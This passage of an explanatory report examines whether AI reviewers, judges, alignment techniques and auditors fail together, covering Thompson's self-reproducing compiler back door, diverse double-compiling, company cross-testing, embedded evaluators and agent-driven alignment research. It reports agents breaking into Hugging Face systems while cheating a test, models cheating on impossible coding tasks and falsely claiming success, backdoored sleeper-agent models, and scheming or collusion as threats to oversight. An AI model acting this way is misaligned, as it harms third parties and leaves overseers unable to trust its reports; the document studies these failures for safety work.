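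Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on labels written by the weaker one. The strong model generally improved more when its errors were less like the weak model's. They also found that popular models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which agrees with the trend Kim and colleagues reported. But both findings rest largely on multiple-choice questions, so flawed answer keys could affect both.

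### Nine judges with about two votes

Companies sometimes use AI models from different developers as a panel of judges and take the majority's verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much such a panel gains from its size. He asked nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to decide whether the second of two statements follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and he treated their most common answer as correct.

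Kohli expressed the result as an effective number of checks. For any two judges, let φ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. Averaging the errors of *k* judges reduces the variance to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of what it would be for one judge, where φ is the average over all pairs. Averaging over *n* independent judges reduces it to 1/n. Setting these equal gives

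n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. However many join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and the first five judges already provide almost 2.

Kohli then compared the panel's accuracy with that of a simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently. He repeated the comparison on two similar datasets and on one where judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt.

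| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 22 points short of the prediction on the first dataset and did no better than its best member on the others. But a developer needs a set of correct answers to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random, who would be right on only 67.5% of the items on average. More complex ways of combining the votes didn't reliably do much better than a simple majority.

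Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. On the MNLI items, pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Using only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

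Kohli allowed for the difficulty of items by grouping them according to how much people disagreed about them, which explained 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 14% with ten. The adjustment may be too small, because the items that divide people need not be the ones that models find hard. The models' errors also give more direct evidence of a shared bias. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

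People seem to be more independent of each other than models are. When Kohli sampled ten human answers for each item, the effective number of independent answers was 5.79, equivalent to about 5.5 for a panel of nine. This comparison favours people, however, because the answer most people gave was treated as correct. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading counts as correct and any model that reads the sentence properly counts as wrong.

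A panel's verdict is still more reliable when it is unanimous. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but when at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A developer could therefore use disagreement to decide which items to send to a person. A unanimous verdict is not proof, however, because the 9.1% error rate is far above the 0.02% expected of independent judges.

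All of these were short classification tasks. An auditor instead searches a long piece of work for problems, and one auditor who finds a real problem can be enough, however the others vote. The effective number could be quite different for audits.

### A second reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to an audit. He used 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts). According to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. The reviewers were Claude (in new conversations), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. They had to list any errors they found, and a program matched their lists to the planted errors.

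One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. In the main comparison, all the reviewers received the same prompt and none saw the original request, so the second reviewer differed in its model, its developer and the software that ran it.

In the same figures, Claude's first review missed 94 errors. The second Claude review missed 86 of those (91%), and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of them (69%).

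But GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. On its own it found 64 errors, while the three Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29. On the 29 artifacts for which Song had complete results, a pair of GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than Claude did in a new conversation.

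The mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, also did not fail independently. Together they found 85 errors, but we would expect about 96 if each had found errors independently at its own rate. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The models had somewhat different strengths. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, Claude scored higher on code (40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5% for Claude). This looks a little like the opposite weaknesses that are beneficial in Littlewood and Miller's theory, but Song didn't test whether the reversal could be due to chance, and the reviewers still missed many of the same errors.

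The results should be treated as preliminary for several reasons. Song worked alone, and the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can verify those reviews. He excluded one set of reviews because most of its text appeared in the script that had created the files. Nobody checked the planted errors or the matching program by hand. That program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. The 56.7% was the highest figure for any mixed pair. The lowest was 44.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song applied the same comparison to another team's published data, he found no clear difference between mixed and same-model pairs.

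Another problem is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. As in Tsui's main experiment, they were not the reviewing model's own misconceptions, so the results could underestimate how much an outside reviewer helps with inherited flaws. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in their crossed experiment by using errors the models had made themselves.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods, and often on the output of existing models. If most published code ties payment keys to login sessions, models from every company may learn the same misreading, and a second model will approve the first one's faulty program. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared architectures fits this kind of explanation. But companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an error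 comes from shared text or similar methods.

Models may also come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations converge as the models improve, because they are all learning about the same underlying world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Two studies from 2025 support parts of this. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a program can translate text embeddings from one model's format to another's. Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein found that different language models produce similar patterns of activation at similar depths. Kim and colleagues suggest that such findings could explain the correlated errors, but didn't test the connection.

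If models' representations converge because they are getting closer to reality, we should mostly expect the models to agree on right answers. Shared errors would need another cause, such as a mistake or a gap in the text that all the models learned from. Two models could also represent a question in almost the same way and still answer it differently.

Convergence is also far from complete. Subliminal learning, for example, transfers traits easily between copies of the same model but weakly or not at all between model families, so models that give similar answers can still differ in how their weights produce them. An experiment could test whether shared text or shared methods lead to shared mistakes by training several models with the same methods on different text, and several more with different methods on the same text. If only the models that shared text made the same mistakes, a developer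 who wanted an independent check would know to look for a model with different training data.

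## Proof checkers, independently built tools and outside auditors

A developer who uses a second model from another company as a checker still has one language model judging another. Other checks work differently. A program that compares two files bit by bit doesn't interpret them, so it can't share a model's misreading of a specification. An outside auditor has less to lose than the company's staff if a product launches late. But these checks also rely on things from the system they examine, such as a specification, a tool or access to records, and a flaw can pass through any of them.

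### A compiler that restores its own flaw

People write programs as source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file a computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and its developers often write it in the language it translates, so they need an old executable of the compiler to build a new one.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that information can pass from one executable to the next without appearing in the source code. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so they write the number 11 in the source code and build a new compiler. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`. From then on, the source code defines `\v` as `\v`, and only the executable contains the number, which it copies into every later version.

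A mistake could survive in the same way. If the programmers had typed 12, every later compiler would use 12, although its source code would look correct.

Thompson used this mechanism to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choice as well as the real one. He also made it recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new version of itself. After building this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who read the source would then find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler with the altered one would put the back door back in. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and that nobody ever detected it.

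Rebuilding the compiler would not remove either the deliberate back door or an accidental wrong number for `\v`, because the flawed compiler would do the rebuilding.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's paper, which he first presented in 2005, develops a method that Henry Spencer had suggested in a short post in 1998. It uses a second compiler to find out whether the first one matches its source code. Let A be the executable under suspicion, *s* its source code and T the second compiler, and let c(s, X) be the executable that results from compiling *s* with X. The method has four steps:

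1. Compile *s* with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the process is repeatable, though a compiler with Thompson's back door would also pass.
2. Compile *s* with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit by bit.

B itself won't match A, because two compilers normally translate the same source code into different machine instructions. But if *s* really is A's source code, B and A should behave the same way and produce identical files when they compile the same program. The first step confirmed that A produces a copy of itself when it compiles *s*, so B should produce a copy of A too. Nobody runs A in the second or third step, so a back door in A can't affect the result.

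The `\v` example shows what the second compiler has to get right.

| Number for `\v` in A | Number in T | Number in c(s, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 11 | 11 | Files match |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | Files differ, which reveals the flaw |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | Files match, which hides the flaw |
| 11 (correct) | 9 | 9 | Files differ, a false alarm |

T can be very slow, and it can have any errors that don't affect how it compiles *s*. An error that does affect *s* will usually cause a mismatch, which somebody can investigate. The method misses a flaw in A only if T has the same one. Wheeler also assumes that T supports every language feature *s* uses, and that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

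Wheeler recommends using a compiler with a separate history to make a shared flaw unlikely. One that predates A is a good choice because its makers could hardly have added code to recognise a compiler that did not yet exist. An old version of A is less convincing because both versions could have inherited a back door from a common ancestor.

This is a strong argument against sabotage, since an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. It is weaker against honest mistakes, because programmers who work separately can share a misconception, as Knight and Leveson found. But the two compilers would have to share a mistake that affects this particular program, which is much less likely than sharing any mistake at all.

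*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) extends the method to compilers built with a different parent compiler. A separate compiler first compiles the parent's source code, and the resulting program then compiles the source code of the compiler being tested. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

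A match proves only that the executable corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a back door or an error, both files will contain it too. But people can now look for the flaw by reading the source code, a check that Thompson's attack had made useless.

The method works because there is exactly one right output to compare with. A language model's review of a program has no single right output. Two sound reviewers can word their reports differently and even notice different problems, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that either is flawed.

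### What running a program and checking a proof can settle

Running a program exposes crashes and shows what it does with a given input, but as the "at most" experiment showed, somebody still has to supply the right answer. Tests also cover only the inputs somebody chose, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, a person or a model states in logical notation what a program must do, then writes a proof that the program does it. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the stated assumptions by the rules of logic. A flawed model can safely write the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid step whoever wrote it. Developers can also keep the part of the checker that accepts or rejects steps small enough to examine closely.

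But the checker takes the statement as given. Suppose the model that misread the rule about payment keys proves this:

*For every login session and key, the program makes at most one charge.*

The proof is correct, and the checker accepts it, but the program can still charge a customer twice if she logs out, logs in again and resends the same key. The statement being proved should have begun "for every customer and key". A better proof checker would accept the proof too, because the error is in the statement.

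Wheeler used a program called Prover9 to prove that his compiler method works. Software can establish that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real world, and Wheeler discusses the two questions separately. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they argue that a mathematical guarantee can rest on a definition of safety so narrow that it permits some catastrophes.

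A reviewer can test a statement by trying it on a case with a known answer. In the payment example, the reviewer could check whether a record of a double charge violates the statement. It doesn't, which exposes the misreading. But the reviewer must already know that the second charge is wrong, and the model that wrote the statement would mark that charge as correct.

Even a proof of the right statement usually covers only the source code. A compiler like Thompson's could still add a back door during compilation, so a developer who wants a guarantee about the executable needs to check the compiler as well.

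### Whether alignment techniques fail together

AI companies have no single technique that reliably makes a model safe, so they combine several and hope that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. As with N-version programming, the benefit depends on how independently the techniques fail.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques to find conditions that could make several of them fail at once. Four use feedback or supervision of some kind:

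- training on human feedback
- training on AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge

Like the projection methods that removed hedging, representation engineering changes a model's activations. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

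The table gives their judgments of which techniques have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
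| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
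| Models generalize dangerously from safety training | All except Scientist AI | None |

The techniques that are easiest to use today, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, have the most weaknesses in common. All three share five of the seven weaknesses, and the last two are rated the same on all seven. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because at least one of them should work in every condition except dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

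These are arguments about how the techniques should behave, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. Some entries in their table could easily change. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also expect representation engineering to work on models of any capability because it finds the internal features that drive a behaviour. That seems optimistic, given how hard it was for Fein and colleagues to remove sycophancy from reward models.

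Some direct evidence shows techniques failing together. Dung and Mai cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, further training on good examples and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably. For a fuller test, researchers could plant many different flaws in model organisms, apply each technique separately, and record which flaws survive. They could then calculate an effective number of techniques, as Kohli did for judges.

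Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but suggest these may be valuable because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. Outside audits belong to this group.

### Companies that test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor supplied the staff, money and tests, but the company being tested still provided access to its models and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company let the other examine its training process or its internal use of AI.

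Anthropic found some sycophancy in all the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested, except OpenAI's o3. So a company can detect a flaw in a competitor's model even if its own models have the same flaw, as long as its researchers know to look for it. The exercise was less suited to finding flaws that neither company had thought of. Two companies that train similar models, and use those models to help with testing, may also overlook the same things.

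### How much an audit can establish

Cross-testing shows how a model behaves under test, but much of what makes a company's AI safe or dangerous falls outside those tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose auditing whole companies, including how they use AI internally, protect their models from theft and make safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

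AAL-1 represents the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models. At this level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. AAL-2 gives them more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

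At the higher levels, auditors would rely less on the developer's word, but the developer would still own the records, computers and models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see training processes, records of decisions and the insides of models. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. To protect auditors' independence, they propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

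They suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly with the auditors. This could reintroduce a flaw, because if the developer's own model writes the summary, it may leave out whatever it treats as unimportant, and the auditors will have no record of the omission.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. The paper also recommends a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

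### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside AI companies because testing a finished model comes too late. A model can do harm within the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

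In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The two companies have acted on these pledges at different speeds.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started to give a team from METR employee-level access and confidential information. METR chooses its own staff and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security firms. One commentator, who puts METR's team at six people, welcomes the access but argues that a team that size can't audit a leading AI company because it will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that large banks have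 whole teams of resident examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a large consulting firm that is much less financially independent of Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

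OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and welcomes the agreements, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said they fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary September agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors, and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. The assessors are independent organisations, but OpenAI still decides how much they see.

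Even with formal access, outside evaluators who rely on employees to tell them where to look will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, but such fear would limit what evaluators learn whatever the reason for the dismissals.

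The developer can also shape an audit by choosing which questions it asks evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This gives them something definite to test, but if the developer chooses the claims, they could all be true and still leave out a serious risk, just as a proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

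### How far an auditor should be from the developer

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that all these arrangements leave too much power with the developer. He compares a company that governs its own AI to a football team that referees its own match. If a system that evaluates itself drifts, its evaluations can drift too. Even if they were perfect, nobody outside could verify that, so they would lack the legitimacy of an independent judgment. Courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators are all separate from the parties they judge.

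Sawaf also finds outside regulation inadequate, because regulators see AI systems mostly through what the companies report. He proposes a separate layer of software between the AI and its users. It would examine every prompt before it reaches the AI and every response or action before it takes effect. The AI company would not be allowed to build, host or maintain this layer, and public authorities would write its rules.

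Sawaf disputes the usual objection to outside oversight, that only insiders have the access and knowledge to understand what a model is doing. He accepts that serious oversight needs deep access, but denies that only the developer can provide that oversight. He argues that a well-designed oversight layer would be both connected to the system and independent of its operator. He leaves the technical details to a later paper and does not test the idea empirically.

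His proposal would make it harder for a company to weaken a check it found inconvenient. But a layer between an AI and its users wouldn't cover how the company trained the model, and it might have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they were running in an internal test. The layer would also need a way to judge what it monitored. Separate ownership would protect it from pressure by the developer, but it could still misread things in the same way as the AI.

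METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that evaluators' access usually depends on companies' cooperation. It lists evaluations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but one of DeepSeek and Qwen models, from June 2025, as having no company involvement. Outsiders can test such models without permission because the developers publish the weights. But the weights don't show how a company uses its models internally or whether its staff ignored a warning. An auditor can get that information only if the company agrees to provide it or the law requires it to. Bank examiners have the legal power to demand such information, while American AI companies' commitments to outside evaluators remain voluntary.

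## AI agents that research fixes for AI systems

In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to have AI do much of the work of making AI safe. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever would lead a team with four years to solve alignment for AI systems much smarter than people, which means getting those systems to do what people intend. The team would first build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

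*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan of this kind that proceeds through a sequence of models. Copies of Agent N and human researchers develop ways to align the next model, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which helps to align and assess Agent N+2. Over time, the agents do a growing share of the research. The plan requires that the initial model, Agent 0, isn't scheming, and that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last.

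A flaw in Agent N could reach its successor, Agent N+1, through the training data Agent N writes, the tests it designs, or its judgment of the results. Suppose Agent N mistakes vagueness for honesty. It might write vague answers as examples of honesty, design an honesty test that rewards them, and conclude from a high score that Agent N+1 is honest. The data, the test and the conclusion would be consistent because they all share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that once agents propose their own measures of alignment, a flaw in a measure will affect all later research that tries to improve on it.

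### Research that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, while a fuzzy task lacks one. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is systematically wrong, and these are the tasks that concern them.

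They think alignment research involves many such tasks. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually measure capability directly, but those who want a safe one can't test it by deploying it where it could do serious harm. Safety researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests, probes and model organisms, then judge how far the results apply to the real model. That judgment is fuzzy, and there is no answer key to check it against.

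Training an agent on human approval could make its errors hard to find. The agent learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss, much like the errors that survive training with an imperfect verifier.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Agents can produce research faster than people can review it carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

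Human research contains many errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way but doubt that alignment research can rely on such correction. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

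Current models make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the companies caught those errors. The claim that errors in agents' research will be harder to spot than errors in human research still rests on argument. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers flawed research by both people and agents, hiding who wrote it, and comparing how many errors the reviewers miss in each.

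### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how agents behave, all ten could be misleading.

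To illustrate how much this matters with made-up numbers, suppose the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper reports an experiment that gives a reassuring result every time if the agent isn't scheming and half the time if it is. Each paper also relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the result is reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. If the agent is scheming, each paper therefore has a reassuring result with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

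If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated assumptions, the odds of scheming after ten reassuring results are

(0.2/0.8) × 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

If they all rely on the same assumption, the odds are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.025

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
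| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the shared assumption makes scheming about 39 times as likely as it would otherwise be, although each paper is as reliable as before. Ten more papers barely lower the chance of scheming. A single study that cut the chance of the assumption being wrong from 10% to 1% would lower it far more, to about 0.3%.

Agents that share weights and training data may make the same assumptions, but human reviewers and anyone who uses the same methods may make them too. Having another company's model write half of the papers might not help, then.

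Some connections are also hard to detect. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even if no two are correlated. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In one, three papers are all wrong, and in each of the others only one is wrong, a different one each time. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, whereas three independent papers would all be wrong only an eighth of the time. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges depends only on pairs, so it would give the same result for these papers as for three fully independent ones.

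An assessor could keep the connections manageable by relying on a few important papers, but the result would then depend on who selects them, and the selector may be an agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. They would score the studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would leave people less to check, but if the original conclusions shared a mistake, studies that captured them well would reproduce it.

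The arithmetic shows that ignoring a shared assumption produces false confidence, but not how often agents or people would ignore one. The evidence that models make the same errors comes mostly from short questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers still need to test how well agents can combine correlated evidence.

### Agents that search for training methods

Some alignment research is much easier to check, and agents already do it well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks (in which users trick a model into helping with harmful requests), prompt injection (in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias,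 privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared the results on a leaderboard and forum. The agents couldn't see the test questions and weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's output.

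The score on each benchmark measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so that agents couldn't do well by improving on only one benchmark. A method that closed 64% of one gap and 1% of another would score √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%, instead of the ordinary average of 32.5%.

The fixes generalised well. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also improved the model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure. The chosen methods still helped when applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also made the models safer in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another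 scores the result. Petri was a proper held-out test because nobody had used it to select the methods.

Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others the team hadn't worked on. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

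Even with several benchmarks, higher scores didn't always mean a safer model. When Chen and colleagues audited methods for reducing deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, and the top method scored 5.7. The untrained model scored 7.5. The methods may have already gained all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been near their limit. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

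The check for lost ability could also miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, because it rejected a method only if a model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions clearly fell. Scores on following instructions fell after all ten of the reported fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### Why the agents are hard to compare with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

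But the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents tried method after method. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can produce far more promising methods than people can, and that people can then refine them. A fairer contest would give the researchers the same computers and leaderboard.

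### Fixes made from the flawed model's own answers

About 74% of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed used text written by the model they were trying to fix. Such text might carry the model's flaw, and consistency training did make some flaws worse. But some of the best methods also used such text. Chen and colleagues audited only a small selection of the methods, so the 74% isn't a success rate.

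The winning method for deception shows how this can work. The small Gemma model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it might give another answer if a user offered it a tip to say what they wanted to hear. The agents collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. They also included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The method closed 82% of the gap.

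The model's own answers were safe to use because the flaw appeared only under pressure, unlike the sycophancy that Africa and Mani planted. The agents also used information from outside the model, including lists of true facts and rules for filtering its answers.

The model's own text alone was not enough. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search but restricted what the agents could use.

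| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of public examples | 6.0% |
| Imitation of any examples, including the model's own text | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Most of the unrestricted methods also altered the model's activations, typically pushing them away from the direction associated with sycophancy. The best method used the altered model as a teacher for the original. Each row comes from a single search on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

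These results are good evidence that a fix can use a flawed model's text and representations without inheriting the flaw. They provide less evidence about whether the fix inherits flaws from the agents that designed it. The agents were Claude models and the models they repaired came from other developers, so no system was repairing itself.

### Different agents, similar ideas

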